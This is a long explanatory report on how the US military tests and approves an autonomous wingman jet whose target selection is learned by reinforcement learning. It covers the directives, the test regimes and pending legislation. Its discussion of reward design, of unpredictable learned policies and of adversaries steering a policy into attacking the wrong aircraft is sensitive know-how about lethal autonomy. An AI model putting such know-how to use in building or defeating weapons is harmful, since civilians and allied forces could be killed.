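# Testing and approving weapons that learned to target by reinforcement learning

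## What is being tested, and what counts as approval

Armed forces test a new weapon and collect approvals for it before they give it to troops. In the United States, test agencies judge whether the weapon works under combat conditions, engineers whether it is safe to operate, and lawyers whether its use would be lawful. For some autonomous weapons, several of the most senior Pentagon officials must also give their approval. These procedures developed for machines whose behaviour somebody had written down in advance, so if a missile turned left, a designer could find the line of code that made it turn.

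Software trained by reinforcement learning has no such line. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has flown a modified F-16 fighter controlled by software trained this way. The tactics of such a system exist only as a very large set of numbers, called weights, inside a neural network (a layered mathematical function that training adjusts). A tester cannot work out what the aircraft will do by reading the weights.

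### The steps of an engagement

In an air-to-air engagement, the system detects an object, classifies it, tracks it, selects it as a target and engages it. On a modern fighter, software plays a part in all five steps, but only some of that software learns.

Detection is mostly hand-written signal processing. The radar compares the energy returning from a patch of sky with the background around it, and reports an object where the difference passes a threshold that engineers set. Tracking is usually hand-written too. A filter predicts where the object should be next, takes a new measurement, and blends the two into a running estimate of position and speed, called a track. For classification, developers train a recogniser on examples, because nobody can write down everything that makes one aircraft's infrared image or radar signature differ from another's. Weapons of this kind are in development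 now. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers a survey by Congress's audit office of Pentagon AI projects, including target recognition.

Reinforcement learning changes target selection and engagement. Traditionally, a pilot made these decisions, or the system followed written rules such as "take the nearest threat first".

The wingman is a hypothetical uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters and carries air-to-air missiles. Its radar and tracking filter are conventional. A learned recogniser helps to label each track as hostile, friendly or unknown. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, uses the labelled tracks to manoeuvre the aircraft, choose targets from the tracks labelled hostile and decide when to shoot. A human commander assigns an area and a time window and arms the weapons. After that, no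 person approves individual shots, which makes the wingman an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons.

This mixture of written and learned parts is normal. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a driverless ground vehicle whose camera processing is learned and whose route planner may follow hand-written rules. The guidebook advises testing each component alone and then again inside the whole system, since some interactions appear only there. One such interaction is clear from the wingman's design. The policy cannot check the labels it acts on, so a mistake by the recogniser can lead it to attack the wrong aircraft even when it flies well.

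### How the learned parts learn

The recogniser learns from images and radar signatures that people have collected and labelled with the correct answers. The network guesses an answer for each example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because the correct answers are known, testers can then count the network's mistakes on examples that were not used in training. A network can still score well for the wrong reason. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that brakes for a certain shade of red instead of for stop signs.

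In reinforcement learning, the network learns from scores it receives in a simulator, without being given the correct answers. At each step the simulator gives the wingman's network a *state*, a list of numbers for its own speed, height, fuel and remaining missiles, and the position, velocity and label of every track. The network returns an *action*: a turn, a throttle setting, a choice of track, and whether to fire or hold. The simulator then advances by, say, a tenth of a second and returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. This repeats until an aircraft is shot down or time runs out, and each complete engagement is one training *episode*. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, written $\pi$.

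Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a kill worth 1 point that comes 400 steps from now is worth about 0.67 today. In one common family of methods, the algorithm plays a batch of episodes and then asks, for every action taken, whether the rewards that followed were better or worse than usual from a state like that one. It adjusts the weights to make the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so. Then it plays another batch. A training campaign may run to millions of episodes, against scripted opponents or against earlier copies of the policy.

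The points that developers assign in training can produce a tactic that nobody wrote. Suppose they award 1 point for shooting down a hostile aircraft and deduct 0.2 for each missile fired. A shot with a 25 percent chance of success is then worth 0.25 − 0.2 = +0.05 points on average, so, ignoring other uses for the missile, the policy will drift towards taking it. If the deduction is raised to 0.3, the same shot is worth −0.05 points, and the policy will drift towards holding fire.

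The missing answer key makes testing harder, because experts may disagree about the right move at a given moment in an air battle, and only the outcome of the whole engagement yields a score. A policy's actions also determine which states it meets next, whereas a recogniser's answers do not alter the pictures in its test set. A changed policy therefore meets different situations, and a fixed collection of test cases no longer represents them.

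### Four meanings of "nondeterminism"

People who write about testing AI often call AI systems nondeterministic. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, uses the word "stochastic". These words can refer to at least four different things, and a remedy for one does not help with another.

The policy may choose actions at random. It has to do this during training, because a program that always repeated the best action it had found so far would never find a better one. The network produces probabilities, perhaps 70 percent hold and 30 percent shoot, and the software selects an action at random according to them. After training, the developers can keep the random selection, which makes the aircraft harder for an enemy to anticipate, or have the software always take the most probable action. If they keep it, testers have to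 repeat each test. An action with a 1 percent chance of appearing in each run will fail to appear in 100 runs about 37 percent of the time.

Repeated training runs also give different policies. Training starts from random weights and passes through random engagements, and the Department of Defense warns testers in the manual that identical training inputs can yield different models. Two runs of the wingman's training might reach the same average score, but one policy might shoot early from long range while the other closes in first. A test result therefore applies to one particular set of weights and is little evidence about the training process that produced them. The wingman's weights are frozen before the test and it does not keep learning in flight, so the result still applies to it.

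Noise in sensors and timing is a third source of variation. The radar's position estimate may be off by a few metres, a message from the crewed fighter may arrive late, or the computer may finish a calculation a few milliseconds behind schedule. This is an old problem that also affects hand-written autopilots. Developers can replay the same noise exactly in a simulator, but not in flight, where they can never repeat a test point under identical conditions.

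The remaining difficulty is sensitivity, where a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. Sensitivity does not depend on chance, so a frozen network that always takes its most probable action can return the same output for the same input every time and still be very hard to predict.

A toy network makes the point. Its building block is a unit that passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Two such units can compute

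$$T(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac{1}{2}),$$

which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to one half, then falls back to 0 as $x$ reaches 1. Feed the result into an identical second pair and the output has two peaks, because the first pair sweeps through the full range twice. Each further pair doubles the number of peaks, so ten pairs, twenty units in all, give 512. Now let a tester try this network at 513 evenly spaced inputs, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/512. The output is 0 every time. Halfway between any two neighbouring test points, it is 1. If 0 stands for "hold" and 1 for "shoot", the tester has recorded 513 correct refusals to fire and has learned nothing about the inputs in between.

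This result requires deliberately awkward weights, and trained networks are usually much smoother. Still, ordinary training does not guarantee smoothness, and the wingman's policy has many inputs where the toy has one. Flight also adds feedback. Suppose the gap between two nearly identical engagements grows by 1 percent at every decision. After 1,000 decisions, which take 100 seconds at ten per second, the gap has grown about 21,000-fold. A difference of one metre has become about 21 kilometres, and the two engagements are no longer alike.

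In a real test these causes mix, because sensitivity enlarges the small differences that noise introduces. If the wingman shoots on Monday and holds fire on Tuesday on the same test card, a tester cannot tell from the outcome alone which cause was responsible. Recording the exact inputs and replaying them through the frozen network on the ground would help. If the replay reproduces both actions every time, the policy was not choosing at random, and a difference between the two days' inputs explains the change.

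### Developmental, operational and live fire testing

American forces divide testing into three kinds. Developmental testing is done while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check that it meets its specifications. The contractor and government test teams share the work. For the wingman, it would include scoring the recogniser on images it was not trained on, running the policy through simulated engagements, and making early flights.

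Operational testing checks whether the finished system works in its mission. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), a test agency plans and runs the testing with trained military operators, realistic threats, and equipment that represents what the factory will deliver. The contractor's employees may take part only in the roles they would have in a real deployment. Large programs must undergo an "initial operational test and evaluation" before full-rate production. Programs on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route, hold an operational demonstration instead.

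Live fire testing covers survivability (whether the system withstands attack) and lethality (whether its weapons do the intended damage). By default it includes a test on a complete, combat-loaded system, though the Secretary of Defense can waive this test. For AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense manual extends live fire testing to attacks on the model, such as corrupting the training data or feeding the sensors inputs designed to mislead. So if an enemy paints an aircraft to fool the wingman's recogniser, that counts as a survivability problem.

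However, Manual 5000.101 has no procedure for testing the part of the wingman that chooses targets and decides when to shoot. The Department of Defense wrote the manual with supervised learning (training on labelled examples) in mind and explicitly excluded reinforcement learning until test procedures mature. The manual requires an independent test dataset that testers keep from the developers, which suits the recogniser. The general instruction on operational testing still applies to the whole aircraft.

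All three kinds of testing rely on the assumption that results at the tested points can be used to predict results between them. Testers pick combinations of speed, altitude, weather and threat, fit a statistical model to the results, and use it to fill the gaps. This works well for airframes and missiles because physical quantities such as drag and missile range mostly change gradually with speed and altitude. Where they change abruptly, as they do near the speed of sound, engineers know to add test points. The pilot handled most of what the tests could not predict.

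For a learned component, that support is weaker. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that there may be no physical model that can consistently predict the component's outputs, and puts the possible combinations of conditions in the billions to trillions. Ten factors with ten settings each give ten billion combinations. Covering them at ten test flights a day would take 2.7 million years, while a simulator running 1,000 engagements a second would need about four months. Testers therefore turn to simulation, and their results depend heavily on whether the simulator is accurate.

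Armed forces approve human pilots after a limited number of check flights, even though nobody can predict a pilot's behaviour from their neurons. Examiners can generalise from a few flights because they already know a great deal about how people see, tire and panic. Nobody yet has comparable background knowledge about a policy newly trained in a simulator, so the comparison with pilots offers only limited support for approving one in the same way.

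The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live fire testing. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting director concedes that live tests cannot cover all combat scenarios, and proposes to reduce or eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. That would save time and catch faults earlier. For a learned policy, it would also mean that more of the evidence came from the developer's own simulator, which is the only place the policy was trained.

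The office also has fewer people to check such evidence. The 2025 cuts eliminated nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, asked whether explicit requirements are needed to make sure that DOT&E oversees middle-tier programs at all. Outsiders will find it harder to follow what happens next because the office has removed all its public reports from its website, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

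### No single certificate

The wingman would need at least five separate decisions, because nobody in this system signs a single approval covering every aspect of a weapon.

| Approval | Who gives it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator accreditation | The accreditation authority for that simulation | Whether its results may serve as evidence for one stated purpose |
| Flight safety clearance | The military service's airworthiness authority | Whether the aircraft may fly, in which configuration and within which limits |
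| Operational test report | The operational test agency, with a separate DOT&E report for programs under its oversight | Whether the system works in its mission with typical users |
| Legal weapons review | Military lawyers | Whether the armed forces can use the weapon lawfully |
| Senior review | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Whether the weapon may enter formal development and, later, the field |

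Other certifications may also apply. A system that exchanges data with other forces needs an interoperability certificate before fielding. A table of certifications in Department of Defense (2019) lists separate airworthiness documents for the Air Force, Army and Navy, along with SEEK EAGLE, the Air Force program that certifies which weapons an aircraft can safely carry and release. The program manager is responsible for working out which certifications apply. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) requires each program to set out its certifications in a test strategy, with the schedule, the tests needed and representatives of the certifying authorities. For programs under DOT&E oversight, operational testing cannot begin until DOT&E has approved the strategy.

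These decisions differ in how binding they are as well as in what they cover. An aircraft cannot fly without a flight clearance. An operational test report only informs the officials who decide on production, who weigh its findings alongside cost, schedule and the urgency of the need, and can still buy a weapon that performed poorly.

Even when each office does its work properly, the approvals do not add up to a judgement of the learned policy. Airworthiness engineers might clear the wingman because a simple monitor stops it from hitting the ground, without assessing when it shoots. An authority might accredit the simulator for estimating how often missiles hit, but that does not establish whether the simulator is good enough to show how the policy chooses between two tracks that cross. The operational testers might report that the wingman wins most of its engagements, while the lawyers need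 to know what it does in the rare ones where a track's label is wrong, and each office may leave that question to another.

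## Finding out which approvals a weapon needs

Every armed aircraft needs a flight clearance, tests and a legal review. Whether it also needs the senior review depends on how the armed forces intend to use it, so one aircraft may need it while another running the same software does not. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023).

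### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by whether the weapon or its operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", even if a supervisor can override it. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced, used the phrase "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human", but the meaning is the same because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

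A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and steer the missile. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, instead of individual targets. If the operator selects a general class, such as every fighter of one model, the weapon does not count as semi-autonomous.

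The definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons don't depend on whether the software learned its behaviour. A ship's gun that follows hand-written rules can be autonomous, and a drone that flies by a learned policy can be semi-autonomous. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes a Pentagon official who expected some autonomous weapons to contain no AI.

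Some critics think the definitions are out of date. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that they need an update because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole "kill chain" (the linked sensors, software and weapons that lead from detection to a strike) as a single weapon system. That would matter for the wingman if its recogniser ran on another aircraft and sent the labels by radio.

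Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where, when and against whom to send the weapon. Those decisions are only effective if the weapon stays within them, so the directive also requires it to complete engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to break off or request the operator's input.

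Testers can check fairly easily whether the wingman stays inside its area and stops on time, but it is much harder to check whether a commander could have foreseen what the policy would do there. A commander who cannot foresee that is exercising judgement over very little of what the wingman does.

### The wingman and the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs the senior review. It contains four questions, and a yes to any of them sends the weapon back to the ordinary acquisition rules:

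1. Does an earlier senior review already cover the weapon, or will the armed forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Does it defend installations or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, by engaging materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) under an operator's supervision?
3. Does it defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, again by engaging materiel under supervision?
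4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel?

"Supervision" here means that an operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

Suppose first that an operator, the pilot of the crewed fighter, chooses each target from the tracks on a screen. The learned policy then flies the wingman's approach and times the shot. Software may time the shot in a semi-autonomous weapon, so the wingman counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The program must document that conclusion before formal development and again before fielding. If program staff are unsure, they can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which includes staff from the policy, engineering, acquisition, legal and testing offices and the Joint Staff.

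If the policy, instead of the pilot, chooses among all the hostile tracks in its assigned area, the wingman needs the senior review, once before formal development and once before fielding. The answer to the first question is no because the weapon is autonomous and nobody has approved one like it before. The answers to the second and third are no because it hunts enemy aircraft instead of defending something, and the answer to the fourth is no because it carries missiles.

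The weights in the two aircraft could be identical. A software setting that makes the policy wait for the pilot's choice would be enough to move the wingman from one category to the other. There are also uses in between:

| How the wingman selects targets | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot picks each track | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The pilot picks one flight of four aircraft, and the policy chooses among the four | Semi-autonomous | No |
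| The policy shoots down missiles aimed at the crewed fighter while an operator supervises | Autonomous, in an exempt class | No |
| The policy chooses among all hostile tracks in an assigned area | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

In the second row, a learned policy decides which of four aircraft to attack first, and the senior officials never review it. The third question on the flow chart is even looser, because it is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. An enemy fighter that turns towards the wingman from 60 kilometres away is arguably a threat to an autonomous vehicle, so a program could describe shooting at it under supervision as defence. The program would then have to argue that a crewed fighter is a "materiel target", a term for which the directive only refers readers to the military dictionary.

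The pilot's choice matters because it stops the policy from picking a bad target out of several. It gives less protection against a wrong label, because at long range the pilot may know nothing about a track beyond what the recogniser has put on the screen. In that case, the pilot and the policy would make the same mistake.

The directive guards against switching a weapon from semi-autonomous to autonomous use without review. The exemption covers only semi-autonomous weapons that have no intended autonomous mode, and commanders may not use a weapon outside its exempt category without specific approval. A program that later removed the pilot's choice would need the senior review. It would also need new tests, because the pilot selected the targets in the earlier ones, so they would provide no evidence about how the policy selects targets.

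British rules depend less on who selects the target. Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI throughout British defence, from office software to weapons. Project teams assess the ethical risk of each use, and the greater the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it. Both versions of the wingman would need that assessment, and the version in which no pilot chooses the target would presumably be rated riskier. Since 2022, British policy has also ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

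### What the directive demands of testers

The testing requirements in Section 3 of the directive apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of which acquisition route a program takes or whether DOT&E oversees the program. Both versions of the wingman would have to meet them.

Testers must put the weapon through realistic developmental and operational tests against adversaries who adapt, and must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". In a hand-written system, such behaviour is an exception that arises when the designers' rules interact in ways they did not expect. Nobody wrote the wingman's tactics, so all of them are emergent in this sense. The testers would have to decide which ones to analyse, and the directive contains no method for choosing.

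They must also verify that any AI is robust "according to design requirements", which helps only if somebody has written suitable requirements. Under the directive, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of the wingman that are not AI, such as the radar. For the AI, including the learned policy, the same office still has to work with the Pentagon's chief AI officer to derive testable requirements from five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Eisner reported from the congressional audit that officials acknowledge AI projects do not always follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines closely.

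Another duty is to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms "on new input data". For the recogniser, engineers can collect images of a new enemy aircraft and train on them. The policy learned from a simulator, so they would have to change the simulator or the reward and train again, and the new policy might behave differently in situations unrelated to the change. Engineers could show that they can retrain the wingman in a weekend without knowing how long it would take to find out whether the new policy is safe.

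The directive requires further testing of any change made after the initial operational test, to make sure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers look for new "operating states", which the glossary defines as variables or vectors reflecting the status of the system. A change to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system moves between these states, may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. For an aircraft with hand-written software and five modes (patrol, intercept, attack, evade and return), the matrix has 25 entries, and an engineer can check each one.

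It is unclear what this means for a learned policy. If testers count only the five modes, retraining the wingman could change its tactics entirely without changing the matrix. If they count the policy's inputs, even 20 numbers divided into ten bands each give $10^{20}$ states and a matrix with $10^{40}$ entries, too many to test.

The directive sets no numerical pass mark. Tests must give "sufficient confidence", and the weapon must be "sufficiently robust". The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. If the wingman attacked the wrong aircraft once in 1,000 engagements, one group of reviewers could accept that rate and another could reject it, and both would be applying the directive correctly.

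The directive ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, and makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It doesn't set a single threshold for all weapons, which would have been hard to justify. The directive covers everything from a gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea to an aircraft that strikes ground targets near civilians, and an error rate that is tolerable for the first could be unacceptable for the second. Each program is therefore left to propose and defend its own threshold, and it can't rely on Manual 5000.101 for guidance because the manual excludes reinforcement learning.

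### Two reviews and a waiver

Three officials conduct each senior review, and all three must approve. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the review before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the review before fielding.

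In a major program, formal development starts at "Milestone B", the decision to begin full engineering work. In other programs, it starts after the preliminary design review. Before it starts, the reviewers must have verified, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that test plans and a preliminary legal review exist, and that the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

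If a weapon's logic is written by hand, the reviewers' staff can read a draft of that logic. The wingman's final policy will not exist yet. An early version may be flying in a simulator, but the developers will retrain it many times before fielding. The reviewers can examine the reward, including whether the penalty for shooting a friendly aircraft is large enough, as well as the simulator, the limits on what the policy may do and the plan for testing it. These checks are useful, but even good results would leave the reviewers unsure how the trained policy will behave, so the second review matters much more for a learned weapon.

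The second review comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. This includes sending a prototype on a real patrol, but not using it in tests, exercises or experiments. At this stage, the reviewers verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, that operators understand its limits, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The program also needs a way to detect changes in the weapon's environment, the data it receives and how it is used.

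An approval does not expire, but a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. The directive does not specify whether retraining a network by the same method, which gives it new weights, changes its algorithm.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The testing duties in Section 3 would still apply, but a waiver could weaken them in practice, because the second review is when somebody outside the program has to be satisfied with the test results before troops get the weapon.

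Little is public about how these reviews have worked in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons have passed, how many have failed, or what evidence satisfied the reviewers. Program offices also have no published precedent for how much testing a learned policy needs.

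Congress's defence committees are entitled to information that the public usually does not receive. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify them within 30 days of a change to the directive. The act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to them on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and the act for fiscal 2026 requires that they be notified of waivers.

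### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security generally. By early December no revised text was public, and it was unclear whether the Pentagon had issued one internally. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, and it is unknown whether or how any revision changes testing.

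The memorandum gives some hints. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of the AI they adopt. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is stricter than the directive's "according to design requirements". If the Pentagon used this definition in the new directive, testers would have to fly the wingman beyond its operating envelope (the conditions in which it is approved to act) and show that it still performed acceptably.

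The memorandum also called for standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days (by 3 October), and for plans for an AI test range. The Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, was to prepare the methods with the Director of National Intelligence and submit them for White House review before any publication. Parts of the methods may be classified, so a contractor without the right clearances might not know how its policy will be tested.

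The administration argues that delay is itself a danger. In the memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption while competitors fielded autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that demand for AI within the national security agencies is surging. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's counter-drone guidance aims to reform the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation,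 the project's leaders expect Hegseth to delegate existing authorities.

Slow approvals do harm soldiers under drone attack. But that is a better reason to speed up the rest of the process than to loosen the senior review, since supervised weapons that shoot down drones to defend a base with people on it are already exempt from it. The review mostly delays weapons that search for targets, whose errors are more likely to kill someone whom nobody meant to attack.

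Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected a week after the memorandum. In a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He also warned that an ally that suffered such an incident might withdraw permission for American forces to use its bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent this, whether it had studied the threat, and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm.

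His point about manipulation is particularly strong for a learned policy. An enemy could exploit the wingman's tactics without understanding them. It would only need to find one situation in which the policy reliably attacks the wrong aircraft and recreate it near an ally's border. Tests that sample ordinary engagements could easily miss such a situation.

### The Senate's defence bill

Several senators want to put the review into law, so that no Secretary of Defense could remove it by rewriting a directive. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) attributes their interest to unease about the administration's AI policies. In January, Hegseth had required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully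 autonomous weapons.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added provisions on autonomous weapons to its defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. They largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). Coons and Reed copied much of the directive's wording, including most of Section 3, but changed who decides and for how long:

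| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Under secretaries for policy and for research, and the Vice Chairman | Under secretary for research alone, starting before prototyping |
| Before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the Vice Chairman | Under secretary for research, after consulting the Vice Chairman |
| Duration | No expiry date | Three years |
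| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt | Not on the list of exceptions |
| Waiver | Deputy Secretary can waive the whole review | Under secretary for research can temporarily waive the updated legal review |

An expiry date makes sense for a learned weapon. Even if its weights never change, enemies will change their tactics, and test results from three years ago may describe engagements that no longer happen. The bill would also reach further than the directive, because it covers any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons. The version of the wingman whose pilot picks every target would probably need a review under the bill. But the bill would concentrate approval in the office in charge of developing new technology and remove the policy office, which is better placed to weigh risks to allies. Liang describes the committee's version as codifying the directive's existing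 review, so that version may not include the change of signatories.

One exception in the Coons-Reed bill comes close to setting a standard for passing a test. The bill generally requires people to monitor autonomous weapons consistently, but the Secretary could exempt a weapon that nobody watches continuously after finding it "safer and more reliable" than supervised alternatives for the same use. The defence committees would then have 30 days to object. For the wingman, testers would have to run versions with and without continuous supervision through the same engagements and compare how often each attacked the wrong aircraft. This comparison avoids the need to agree on an acceptable error rate, but the result would depend heavily on which engagements the testers chose.

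The bill would also change what DOT&E does. Under the directive, DOT&E oversees test standards and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met them. Coons and Reed would have its director "ensure" that every covered weapon works as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. Liang finds the same duty in the committee's text. This duty may make it harder for the director to report that a weapon does not work. The Pentagon also wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

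The committee added requirements from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. According to Liang, operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon must keep records of its "target selection data and logic". The wingman could easily record its inputs, outputs and the version of its weights for testers to replay later, but it could not record its logic in any form that a person could read.

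The proposed incident repository would probably help testers most. It would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses from across the armed forces. If the wingman locks onto a friendly aircraft once in 2,000 engagements, the error very likely won't occur in a test of 50 engagements, but it would eventually occur in a fleet in regular service. Someone would still have to notice and report it, and a near miss in which the policy almost fired may leave no trace unless the recorder stores the probabilities the policy assigned to each action.

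Kelly's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would go furthest towards public standards. It would require DOT&E to publish benchmarks on a website, unclassified as far as practicable, for the reliability, robustness and security of AI in autonomous weapons and for how well people and machines work together.

The House committee's version is less detailed and mostly requires the Pentagon to update its own policy. However, an amendment quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* would extend that policy to AI used to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. That would cover software that ranks tracks for the wingman's pilot, even though the pilot makes the final choice.

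These provisions may not become law. MeriTalk reported that the Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 and the House committee approved its own by 44 to 12. Both chambers then still had to pass their bills, agree on a common text and send it to the president. On 14 July a Senate vote to move towards debate failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60 votes. The last action in LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026), dated 27 July, still concerned the motion to begin debate. If Congress does not pass a defence bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the provisions will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

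## Writing requirements and measures for a learned policy

Before the wingman can be tested, someone has to write down what it must do and how testers will measure whether it does. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) suits the wingman's recogniser but excludes its learned policy. Even without that exclusion, the manual's main method would not work on the policy.

### How the manual tests a recogniser

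The manual calls for four data sets. Developers fit the network's weights to the training set. They use the validation set, which comes from the same population, to compare versions and adjust settings. When learning is complete, developers and testers score the network on a shared test set. The testers then use an independent test set, which shares no examples with the other three and which the developers never see. It has to represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike those in training.

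Keeping the independent set secret matters because developers may repeat the training until the network reaches the required score. If they train twenty versions and keep the one that does best on the shared set, part of its lead is luck with those images, and testing it on the independent set shows how much. This protection weakens each time testers report a score and the developers retrain in response, because the developers learn a little about the hidden examples. The manual's instruction to keep enlarging the independent set should help.

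The manual names three basic measures. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. For the wingman's recogniser, precision is the share of tracks labelled hostile that really are hostile, and recall is the share of hostile tracks that get the hostile label. Suppose the recogniser catches 90 percent of hostile aircraft and wrongly labels 2 percent of all others as hostile. Its scores depend heavily on who is in the sky:

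| | Air battle: 100 of 1,000 tracks hostile | Quiet patrol: 10 of 1,000 tracks hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks labelled hostile | 90 | 9 |
| Other tracks labelled hostile | 18 | about 20 |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| Precision | 83% | 31% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |

On the patrol, accuracy is higher even though more than two-thirds of the tracks labelled hostile are not hostile. A system that never labelled anything hostile would be 99 percent accurate, so a requirement for "97 percent accuracy" would be nearly worthless for this job. A useful requirement would set precision and recall separately and state the mix of traffic. Under the manual, each program sets its own numbers.

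Two short documents accompany the scores. A data card records where the data came from, how people labelled it and what it is meant to be used for. A model card gives the network's intended uses and its results under different conditions. If recall fell sharply for aircraft seen head-on, a commander should be able to find that in the model card.

### The exclusion

The exclusion is in paragraph 1.1.b, which also excludes generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The promised update had not appeared by July 2026. The official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications* from the Department of War (the Pentagon's name for itself since September 2025), still showed the original edition with no changes at that time.

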